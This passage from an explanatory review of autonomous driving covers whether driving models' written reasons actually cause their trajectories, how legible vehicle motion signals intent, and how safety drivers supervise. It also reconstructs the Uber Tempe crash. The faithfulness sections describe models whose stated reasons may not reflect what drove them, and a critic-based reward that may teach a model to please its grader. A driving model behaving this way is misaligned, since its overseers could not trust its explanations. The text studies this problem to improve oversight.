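Mismatched trajectories were also unsafe more often, at 7 of 26 (27%) compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their texts (3%). The best automatic check flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Nine unsafe trajectories is a small sample, and even a check that caught every mismatch would have missed the two that matched their texts.

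### Questions about cause and effect

A model could also write better reasons if it understood cause and effect on the road. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this understanding with 7,285 questions about street scenes. It sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. At a junction, for example, a green light is the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but could step out, and a parked car off to the side is irrelevant. Some questions are about which objects matter, and others are about what would have happened if, say, the light had been red.

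Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best, with 70.6% correct, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although its backbone comes from the same Cosmos-Reason family. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA's reward for consistency between text and trajectory tied the model's reasoning too closely to ordinary driving, but they did not retrain any model to test this.

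A score below chance needs a second explanation, since a model that knew nothing should do as well as guessing. The researchers marked an answer wrong whenever their software couldn't read it, and a model trained to write one sentence about its next manoeuvre may be poor at answering "yes" or "B", whatever it has learned about traffic.

Across the 13 models, scores on these questions had essentially no correlation with the accuracy of ordinary trajectories (*r* of about −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Because the comparison is between models, it also can't show whether any one model's text steers its own car.

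In a further test, the models had to plan for 1,000 altered scenes, such as one where the light was red, while the images still showed the original scene. Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path appropriately in 16.8% of cases and hardly changed it in 34%. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path appropriately in 48.7%. No human had driven the altered scenes, so an AI agent produced the reference trajectories, with automatic checks for collisions and lane position.

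### Two results for the same model

Chembu and colleagues also inserted false reasons into Alpamayo 1.5 and saw no effect on its path. This result conflicts with the modest influence Manalu and colleagues measured and the stronger one Nguyen and colleagues found in a simulator.

The finding of no influence is based on a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers inserted five texts. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, another called for emergency braking at a red light, and the other three called for faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. The plotted paths coincided.

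| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded drives | One recorded scene | Simulated routes |
| Images | The kind NVIDIA trained on | From another company's cameras | Computer graphics |
| Measurement | Metres, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Curves compared by eye | Metres, compared with the unedited run |
| Influence of the text | Modest | None visible | Strong |

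Part of the conflict may come from how they measured the effect. At 30 mph, a car covers about 86 metres in 6.4 seconds, so an average shift of 0.64 metres is less than 1% of that distance and would be nearly invisible on a plot of the whole path. If the car followed a text about emergency braking, however, it would stop within a few dozen metres, which would be obvious on the plot. The plots therefore show that the text doesn't fully control the car, at least in this scene, but they can't rule out an influence as small as the one Manalu and colleagues measured.

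The difference between those two studies is more likely due to the images than to the choice of scene. Nguyen and colleagues also used a clear road and a green light, and their false texts slowed the car. A model may rely more on its text when the graphics are unfamiliar.

In the single-scene test, Alpamayo's path oddly did not respond to the five texts even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the only information about the scene. The trajectory module may ignore text, or the inserted text may never have reached it. The module takes the backbone's internal numbers as input, not the words, so anyone who changes the words must also recompute those numbers. Nguyen and colleagues did this and checked the procedure by reinserting the original text. Chembu and colleagues don't describe such a check or a paraphrase control.

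They present their result as an example from one scene, and it should not outweigh measurements from hundreds of scenes. The best current estimate is that Alpamayo 1.5's text does influence its path, but usually only slightly when the images are clear. Rerunning the green-light scene with distances in metres and a check on the insertion would do much to settle the question.

### Why consistent text is not enough

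Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A model is mechanistically faithful if the text it generates helps cause the trajectory. In such a model, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would make the car turn right. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the text be consistent with the scene, with itself and with the trajectory, which people can check from the model's outputs without altering the text.

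To make the second kind measurable, the researchers divide the text into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They then check five links:

- the images support the description
- the description supports the justification
- the justification supports the decision
- the trajectory carries out the decision
- the trajectory fits the justification

Each of the five links scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The trace's score is the product of the five, so a single broken link makes the trace inconsistent.

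Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model must pass all five checks. If each step really produces the next, neighbouring steps can't contradict each other. The proof assumes that each step acts through its meaning. ORION's response to a repeated "depicts" shows that text can affect a path without acting through its meaning.

All five links can hold even when the stated reason did not cause the car's action. For example, the text might give a stopped lorry as the reason to slow, and the trajectory might slow, but because of a shadow. Only an intervention, such as deleting the lorry or lightening the shadow, could show whether the lorry or the shadow caused the slowing.

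A car that reasons in short sentences may also be unable to achieve strict mechanistic faithfulness. The researchers' definition requires the trajectory to depend only on the decision, but a driving VLA also needs the images to place the car on the road. CW-Net avoids this problem by using only concept scores to choose among ready-made trajectories, although those scores may carry hidden information. For a driving VLA, it is more practical to test how much of the decision depends on the text.

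The researchers also looked at whether better driving comes with better reasons. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the reasons the two versions gave differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Steering accuracy improved most reliably where the later version gave better reasons, but the trajectory often improved where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. The 200 samples were split among several such categories, so the pattern within each is uncertain. Still, the results are consistent with a model that can learn to drive better without the improvement depending on its stated reasons.

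### Training with a critic

Foutter and colleagues then used the five links as a training signal. They built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that each link holds. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. It was weakest on the links between the images, the description and the justification.

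During reinforcement learning, a driving model earned a reward for an accurate trajectory plus the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. Because of the logarithms, a single link with a low probability lowers the reward sharply. Five links at 90% lower it by about 0.5 points, but if one of them drops to 10%, the reduction grows to about 2.7 points.

The researchers trained several versions on the same kind of data and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data.

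| Training | Traces with all five links consistent | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but increased trajectory error by about 4%. Its advantage over the third method was much smaller and came from the links between text and trajectory. The third method was better at matching the text to the scene, which Pinocchio was weaker at judging.

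Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and graded the final results. A model trained to satisfy a critic that imitates Gemini may learn Gemini's errors along with real consistency, so a panel of human judges would be a stronger test. Like NVIDIA's consistency reward, this reward doesn't test whether changing the text would change how the car drives.

The researchers hoped that more faithful reasoning would help with rare dangers. They used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes, and then to judge whether each model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes against three, too few to show a difference. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that the car should yield but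 produced a path that steered without slowing down.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) addresses the problem in the training labels. A rule-based planner drives, and software turns its internal record of constraints, safety checks and scores into the reasoning text. The text therefore describes what determined the planner's trajectory, unlike an account that a person or GPT-5 writes afterwards. But the driving VLA that learns from these examples is a separate system, and it could still learn to copy the text and the trajectory separately. Researchers would have to edit the VLA's text to find out whether it had.

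## Driving in a way that shows what the car will do next

The car's movement can't contradict the planned trajectory, as a written reason can, because the movement carries out that trajectory. People in the car can also see and feel the movement without a screen. Early, gentle braking suggests the car will stop. A drift towards the edge of the lane suggests it will merge, and a clear stop well short of a crossing suggests it will wait for anyone who wants to cross.

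These cues show what the car will do but not why. If the planner brakes early and smoothly for a shadow, a passenger can feel that the car is stopping without knowing the reason. A cue can also become outdated because planners keep choosing new trajectories. For example, a car may drift left to merge and then abandon the merge.

### Predictable and legible motion

The standard account comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

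Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. The most predictable trajectory to a known goal is therefore the one with the lowest cost, which could include time, distance or discomfort, as in a planner's scoring of its candidates:

predictable trajectory = the ξ with the smallest C(ξ)

Legibility is a score for how much probability an observer gives to the true goal, averaged over time with extra weight on the early moments:

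Legibility(ξ) = ∫₀ᵀ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

- ξ is the whole trajectory, and ξ₀→ₜ is the part the observer has seen by time *t*
- C(ξ) is the cost of the trajectory
- g* is the true goal
- P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability the observer gives to the true goal after seeing that part
- f(t) is the weight at time *t*, which is larger early on
- T is the duration of the trajectory

A score of 1 would mean that the observer was certain of the true goal from the start.

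*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight reach is efficient and therefore predictable, but it leaves the target ambiguous. If the robot curves away from the other object early, the reach is less efficient but more legible, because an observer can tell sooner which object it is reaching for.

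The most predictable motion is sometimes also the most legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the efficient path to one end rules out going to the other. Similarly, a car entering a turn-only lane doesn't need to exaggerate its motion to show that it will turn.

### Stopping or proceeding

Suppose that a car is approaching a crossing and a passenger thinks it is equally likely to stop or proceed. The car brakes early and gently, which the passenger knows is four times likelier if a car is going to stop. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

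P(stop | early brake) = (4 × 0.5) ÷ (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the car instead holds its speed and brakes hard at the end, the probability stays at 0.5 until then. The table shows the scores for both approaches over five seconds, weighted by f(t) = 5 − t.

| Time | Total weight | P(stop), early gentle brake | P(stop), late hard brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 4 s | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
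| 4 to 5 s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Legibility | | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Both cars stop, and in both cases the passenger is sure of it by the last second. The early brake scores higher only because the passenger is more certain during the three seconds in the middle.

The 0.5 for the late brake is approximate, because a steady speed is weak evidence that the car won't stop. If 40% of stopping cars and 10% of proceeding cars brake early, then 60% and 90% do not, and a steady speed lowers the probability of a stop from 0.5 to 0.4.

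If a car reliably brakes early, a safety driver can treat a steady speed near an occupied crossing as a warning. At 10 metres per second, a car 40 metres from the crossing can stop by braking gently, at 1.25 m/s². After two more seconds at that speed it needs 2.5 m/s², and a second after that it needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking. On Motional's track, where emergency braking stopped the car for the cyclist, the late stops could have been a clue that the planner was not responsible, but only to a driver who knew that the planner stopped earlier.

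### Braking that a pedestrian can read

Most experiments on movement as a signal concern people outside the car. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that estimates how a pedestrian will react to each candidate trajectory before choosing one. Its model uses the time gap, which is the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed, and the rate at which that gap is changing. At a steady speed, the time gap shrinks by one second every second. If the car brakes evenly to a stop at the pedestrian's position, it shrinks half as fast. The time gap grows only if the car brakes harder than it needs to.

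The table applies their formula to a car 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. The last column gives the chance that the pedestrian decides to cross on a single look at the car.

| Car's behaviour | Braking at that moment | Change in time gap, per second | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | None | −1 s | 17% |
| Brakes evenly to a stop | 1.25 m/s² | −0.5 s | 20% |
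| Brakes more than it needs to | 3.75 m/s² | +0.5 s | 33% |

The even stop is smooth, and a passenger who knew the car was stopping would expect it, but to the modelled pedestrian the car looks much like one that isn't stopping. A passenger would probably recognise the stop sooner than the pedestrian, by feeling the car slow down.

In simulation, the planner drove on when the pedestrian was 30 metres away. At 40 metres it gave way, braking enough to make the gap grow for a while. At 90 metres it also drove on, because the pedestrian already had time to cross. A short burst of strong braking was the worst option at 30 metres because it was uncomfortable and hardly raised the chance that the pedestrian would cross, partly because the modelled pedestrian looks only once a second and needs the cue to last.

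Amann and colleagues took their model from earlier experiments with people but have not tested the planner itself on anyone. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) found that developers mostly evaluate planners of this kind with simulated humans, which can't report whether a manoeuvre felt clear or threatening. The test of one of the most influential planners had eight participants, who saw the road from above.

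### Drifting before a lane change or turn

In *Coming In!*, a study by Motional and two universities, Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023) put 14 drivers in virtual reality on a busy street, where a car in the next lane was trying to move in front of them. Participants pressed a button if they noticed this and were willing to let the car in.

Everyone let the car in when it first drifted 0.75 metres towards them and then switched on its indicator. When it used only the indicator, 54% let it in. The share was no higher, at 46%, when the car combined the indicator with either leaning 2.5 degrees to the side or drawing level with the gap it was due to enter.

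The drift was the clearest signal, but participants also rated it the most aggressive. One became angry and others felt unsafe. Some may have let the car in to avoid a collision, so the 100% result may reflect pressure as well as how clear the signal was. A smaller drift might be a better compromise. The researchers chose 0.75 metres because it was easier to see in the headset, but they cite an earlier experiment in which drivers found a drift of 0.5 metres significantly more cooperative.

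The lean is one of the few cues that researchers have also tested on people inside the car. Lee and colleagues cite work in which occupants noticed the lean and found it a useful sign of an upcoming lane change, while drivers in the next car mostly missed it or needed the indicator to confirm it. This is probably because occupants feel the lean directly, while other drivers have to spot a small change of angle. A planner could use the lean to inform riders without seeming to threaten anyone else.

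*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses the general problem of several observers. Planners for legible motion usually score the whole trajectory, as if the observer could see all of it. A pedestrian behind a parked van may see only the last few metres, so early braking would inform the passenger but not the pedestrian. Observers may also have opposing aims. For example, a driver who can tell early that a robotaxi will give way could cut in.

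Sideways movement can also show whether a turning car will go first. In *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023) studied 268 encounters in Tianjin, China, between left-turning cars and oncoming cars going straight. Turning drivers who went first tended to steer early and drift sideways before the junction. Those who gave way kept straight until they were in the junction, then turned. The researchers built a planner that first decides whether to go or give way, then considers only trajectories with the matching shape.

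Fourteen people then drove towards either this planner's car or one without the added cues, in a total of 280 simulated encounters. On a five-point scale, the median rating for clarity was 5 with the cues and 3 without, and participants also reported understanding the car's intention earlier (4 against 3). The benefit was less certain when it was unclear who should go first, which is when drivers most need a cue. In those encounters, median clarity was 4 against 3, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because participants were rating their own understanding, a stricter test would be to stop the scene early and ask them what the car was about to do.

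### Progress, comfort and exaggeration

According to research reviewed in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a planner can keep making its motion more legible if developers accept less efficient motion, so they almost always have to balance the two. The most obvious loss is time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second takes 8 seconds to reach the crossing if it brakes evenly from 40 metres away, but 5 seconds if it holds its speed for 30 metres and then brakes hard. The extra 3 seconds don't matter if the car has to wait there anyway, but they do if the pedestrian turns out not to want to cross.

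A self-driving car can react early without making the ride uncomfortable. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) simulated another vehicle changing lanes in front of a self-driving car. When the car predicted the lane change, it reacted about 2.5 seconds earlier and avoided a collision. Its peak braking was 31.5% lower, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 58.7% lower. The ride was even smoother when the car moved aside.

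However, the benefit depends on a correct prediction. If the other vehicle stays in its lane, the people in the car experience phantom braking. This will probably happen more often in a car tuned to react earlier, because it acts on less evidence, but its gentler braking would make the mistake less alarming.

Exaggeration also has a limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a robot's trajectory could depart from the expected one. In their studies, exaggeration within that limit made the motion more legible, but going beyond it confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

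A car can also use movement to express more than its next manoeuvre. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to show 26 pedestrians in virtual reality how confident a car was about giving way to them. In one version, the car braked steadily while a sign on its front showed its confidence as a percentage. In the other, the car slowed down, sped up and slowed again, with larger changes in speed when confidence was low. At low confidence, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped.

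Participants found the sign clearer and more intuitive, and the uneven braking ambiguous, especially at low confidence. The two-goal example suggests why. If slowing down is four times as likely in a car that will stop, and speeding up is four times as likely in one that will proceed, seeing both returns the probability that the car will stop to 0.5. The comparison favours the sign a little, since the car with the sign also braked smoothly. But nobody had explained either signal to the participants, and most pedestrians wouldn't have had an explanation either.

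### Cues that depend on where people learned to drive

The factor of four in the example comes from the observer's experience, so it can differ from place to place. In *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed 83 British and 100 Malaysian students videos of cars and motorcycles approaching a junction. Each video ended just before the vehicle turned or went straight on, and the students had to predict which it would do. The indicator was misleading half the time.

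The British and Malaysian students both did better when the indicator was right. When it was wrong, the British students did particularly badly, while the Malaysian students were better at using the vehicle's position and speed. The researchers had expected this, because drivers in Malaysia use their indicators less consistently. A drift without an indicator might therefore be clear to many riders in Kuala Lumpur but easy for riders in London to miss. Using the drift and the indicator together would suit both groups, provided that they agree.

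DiPirro, Sandhaus and colleagues, in *Characterizing Cultural Differences in Naturalistic Driving Interactions*, ran the same simulated junction experiment in New York and Haifa and found that drivers in the two cities also dealt with each other differently. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, compared how cautiously pedestrians crossed in front of automated and human-driven cars. The type of car made a significant difference in Newcastle, England, but not in Toronto.

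One response is to train the car on local driving. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, using a model of how human drivers negotiate junctions without traffic lights. Fifty New York drivers met three simulated cars: one that used this model to respond to them, one that always gave way and one that never did. The responsive car caused less stress and hesitation.

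Responsiveness may not have made the difference, because the car that always gave way was also hard to read. It slowed down and then crept towards the junction at a constant speed without stopping, so a driver waiting for it to stop would have had good reason to hesitate. Adding a car that always gave way with a clear, early stop would separate the benefit of responding to other drivers from the benefit of braking in a way that is easy to read.

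## What a safety driver can use in the seconds available

A safety driver who is unsure whether the car will stop can wait for a clearer sign, but the car keeps moving. Supervising it takes five steps. The driver has to notice that something needs attention, understand what it is, predict how the car will respond, decide whether to intervene, and act. The times below are invented but plausible for a car travelling at 18 metres per second, about 40 mph.

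| Step | Example | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a pedestrian at the kerb step out | 0.5 s | 9 m |
| Understand | Realises that she is going to cross | 0.5 s | 9 m |
| Predict | Judges that the car won't slow down | 0.5 s | 9 m |
| Decide | Chooses to brake, not steer | 0.25 s | 4.5 m |
| Act | Presses the pedal | 0.25 s | 4.5 m |
| Total | | 2 s | 36 m |

Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 23 metres, so this driver can stop for a pedestrian who steps out at least 59 metres ahead. The car also travels 36 metres during a two-second glance at a display. If a pedestrian steps out 59 metres ahead just as the glance begins, the car passes that point before the driver touches the brake.

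Real drivers overlap these steps, and training can shorten some of them. Uber told its test drivers to keep a foot hovering above the brake pedal, which shortens the last step. Supervision adds the prediction step. Somebody driving by hand who sees a pedestrian step out brakes, but a supervisor also has to work out whether the car is about to brake. The car travels 18 metres for every second the supervisor waits to find out. A display of where the car plans to stop could shorten the wait, provided reading it takes less time than it saves.

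### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with one safety driver, and its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
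|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

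The software predicted an object's path from its classification and past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as it would for any vehicle or bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

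At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that path no longer worked and the software registered an emergency. Based on the logged speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian and would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. It could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s².

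The software then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After that second, the design still ruled out hard braking, because even the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software ordered a gradual slowdown.

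The operator had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity. According to NTSB, the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement while driving, and let operators log unusual events. NTSB does not mention it displaying detected objects or their classifications.

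The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency.

### What a better display could have changed

Uber fixed the classification problem, which no display could have solved, by changing its software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The modified Volvo also came with Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system avoided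 the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was watching her phone, so she would have missed a picture on the tablet but might have noticed a sound. About 19 minutes before the crash, an audible alert warned her that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At that pace, an alert at the start of action suppression would have come far too late, and Volvo's collision warning, which sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulations, would also have been too late. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification began to switch back and forth, would have left her about 0.8 seconds to brake, enough to roughly halve the car's speed. She might have responded faster to an urgent alarm than to a routine one. But classifications probably switch for plenty of harmless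 objects, and operators who hear an alarm each time will learn to ignore it.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond after the pedestrian came into view. The operator would have seen her through the windscreen and needed to know only whether the car was going to stop. In the last 1.5 seconds the car began to slow slightly, but for a right turn at the next junction. An operator could easily have taken this for a response to the pedestrian and waited. A display that gave the turn as the reason might have prevented that mistake, if the operator could have read it without losing sight of her.

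Until the autumn of 2017, Uber avoided this problem by putting two operators in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and logged unusual events. Uber removed the second operator after the tablet made logging simpler. This allowed it to run more cars but left one person to do both jobs, and the NTSB found that it also removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and added a camera system that alerts them when the one at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

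### Keeping watch over a car that rarely fails

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time goes on, which researchers call vigilance decline. Complacency is a separate problem in which a supervisor checks less carefully than the system requires, usually because the system has worked well so far. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting the failures of a system that seldom fails. Making the car more reliable can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

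The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel more than half a kilometre. It came on her first lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash, so she wasn't simply getting tired towards the end. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, although streaming a show was also a deliberate breach of the rules. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its cameras, yet in less than a year it caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy.

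Tiredness adds to the problem. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reviews evidence that monotonous automated driving causes passive fatigue, and that inactivity and side tasks make it harder to take over safely. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026), 16 American owners of cars with driver-assistance systems described what supervising those systems was like. One said he was always a hundredth of a second from grabbing the wheel and found it exhausting. On familiar highways, he said, "you can sing and dance and eat dinner in there", as long as you hold the wheel and look down the road.

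Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise show the same weakness in cars sold to the public. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. KTVZ (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away, and that the cars' driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. One of the drivers was intoxicated and using a phone.

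The NTSB now wants cars like these to warn drivers about short glances that add up over time, and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. The Tempe recordings show that in the last three minutes or so, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of those looks lasted three seconds or more. A monitor with a three-second threshold would have missed the other 16.

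Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about what the system is currently doing, such as believing it is still steering after it has switched off. Perry and Ammari found several ways this can start, including drivers accidentally switching the system off by touching the brake out of habit before a corner or flinching while resting a hand on the wheel. These drivers noticed and took over, so they weren't confused for long, but a driver who failed to notice could be in a moving car that nobody was controlling. A distinct sound can prevent this, because there is no uncertainty about whether the system is on, and the driver can hear the sound without looking away from the road.

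### What the car is doing, why, and what comes next

A display can give three levels of information beyond whether the system is on. The first is what the car is doing, such as braking. The second is why, such as an obstacle ahead. The third is what the system predicts will happen next and its confidence, for example that the car will stop in 30 metres, with a 60% chance that the obstacle is real.

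The first level adds little for a driver who can already feel the braking, unless it comes early. The second level can help the driver understand faster, especially if it directs their eyes to something they have missed. The third level is the most directly relevant to whether the driver should intervene, but it takes the longest to read and depends on a forecast.

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared the first two in an early experiment with 64 university students, who drove a 12-kilometre simulated course. The students steered throughout, but the car braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice told some students how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both. The rest heard nothing.

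Students who heard only the "how" message drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering. Students who heard only the "why" message drove no differently from those who heard nothing, although drivers who heard a reason rated the car more highly. The result may therefore reflect the harm of announcing an action without a reason more than the benefit of giving one.

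The experiment's evidence is too weak to justify its frequent use as a design rule. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly between groups. They also report that the combined message made drivers the most anxious, but the printed scores don't match this. They define a higher score as a more positive feeling, yet the group they describe as feeling worst scored 15.57 and the group they describe as feeling best scored 11.75. The students never had to take over from the car, and every obstacle was real, so the experiment can't show what a supervisor would do during phantom braking, when the car would announce "Obstacle ahead" on an empty road.

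*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, covers four experiments, two in a simulator with voice alerts and two on public roads with a visual display. Advance alerts made drivers more alert and less anxious in all four, but drivers could not process several messages at once. In a University of Michigan simulator study, explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted, co-author Lionel Robert told DBusiness.

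A car can easily give advance notice of a planned lane change, but in an emergency, advance notice may delay braking. At 18 metres per second, a car that waits for a one-second announcement to finish travels 18 metres before it brakes. If the car brakes at once, the explanation can come only during braking or afterwards, when it can still help the driver decide whether to press the accelerator.

Reasons also take effort to process. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite a study by Avetisyan and others in which explanations of what a detected object meant for the car earned the most trust but increased mental workload. Another study they cite found that drivers prefer explanations only in critical situations. Drivers have the least time to listen in those situations, which favours very short messages. Rakotonirainy and colleagues suggest adjusting the length to the driver, since an experienced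 driver may need only a brief cue while a novice needs the full reason.

None of these findings shows that drivers take over faster or more safely when they know the car's reasons. Trust and preference are easier to measure, and higher trust could slow a takeover if the driver waits for the car to act. The evidence for showing uncertainty is similarly indirect. The concept display made Motional's safety driver more cautious around cyclists, but this happened over repeated tests rather than in the seconds before a collision. A percentage is probably most useful as a guide to how closely to watch the next stretch of road. In an emergency, a single sound that means "brake now" demands less of the driver.

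Some students drifted off the road after hearing "Car is braking," which is a reason to doubt the prediction in Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* that drivers will pay more attention to a car that talks to them.

### The theories drivers invent

Owners of driver-assistance systems rarely get any reasons for what their cars do, so they make up their own. Most of the people Perry and Ammari interviewed drove Teslas, and all had owned their cars for at least six months. One thought the system became overwhelmed when there were too many people and vehicles nearby. Another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought the opposite, that it needed steady traffic and stopped working without enough input. A third had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight at large boxes and potholes, and a fourth concluded that the system avoided only things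 that looked like cones.

These folk theories are mental models that people build from experience, without technical knowledge. Drivers used them to decide when to supervise closely and when not to use the system at all. One man avoided using it in crowded tourist areas. Another had learned to intervene when leaving a highway for a slower road, because the car didn't slow down quickly enough. A rule like this can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. A driver who doesn't use the system on crowded streets because he thinks the computer gets "overwhelmed" is safer if the system does badly in crowds, whatever the cause.

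Drivers run into trouble when they apply a theory about the car beyond the cases it came from. A driver who saw the car avoid a deer once and concluded that it handles large animals may wait too long for it to avoid the next one. Drivers also have few cases to learn from. If the car always brakes on a stretch of highway with a bridge, a bend and a worn lane marking, any of the three could be the cause.

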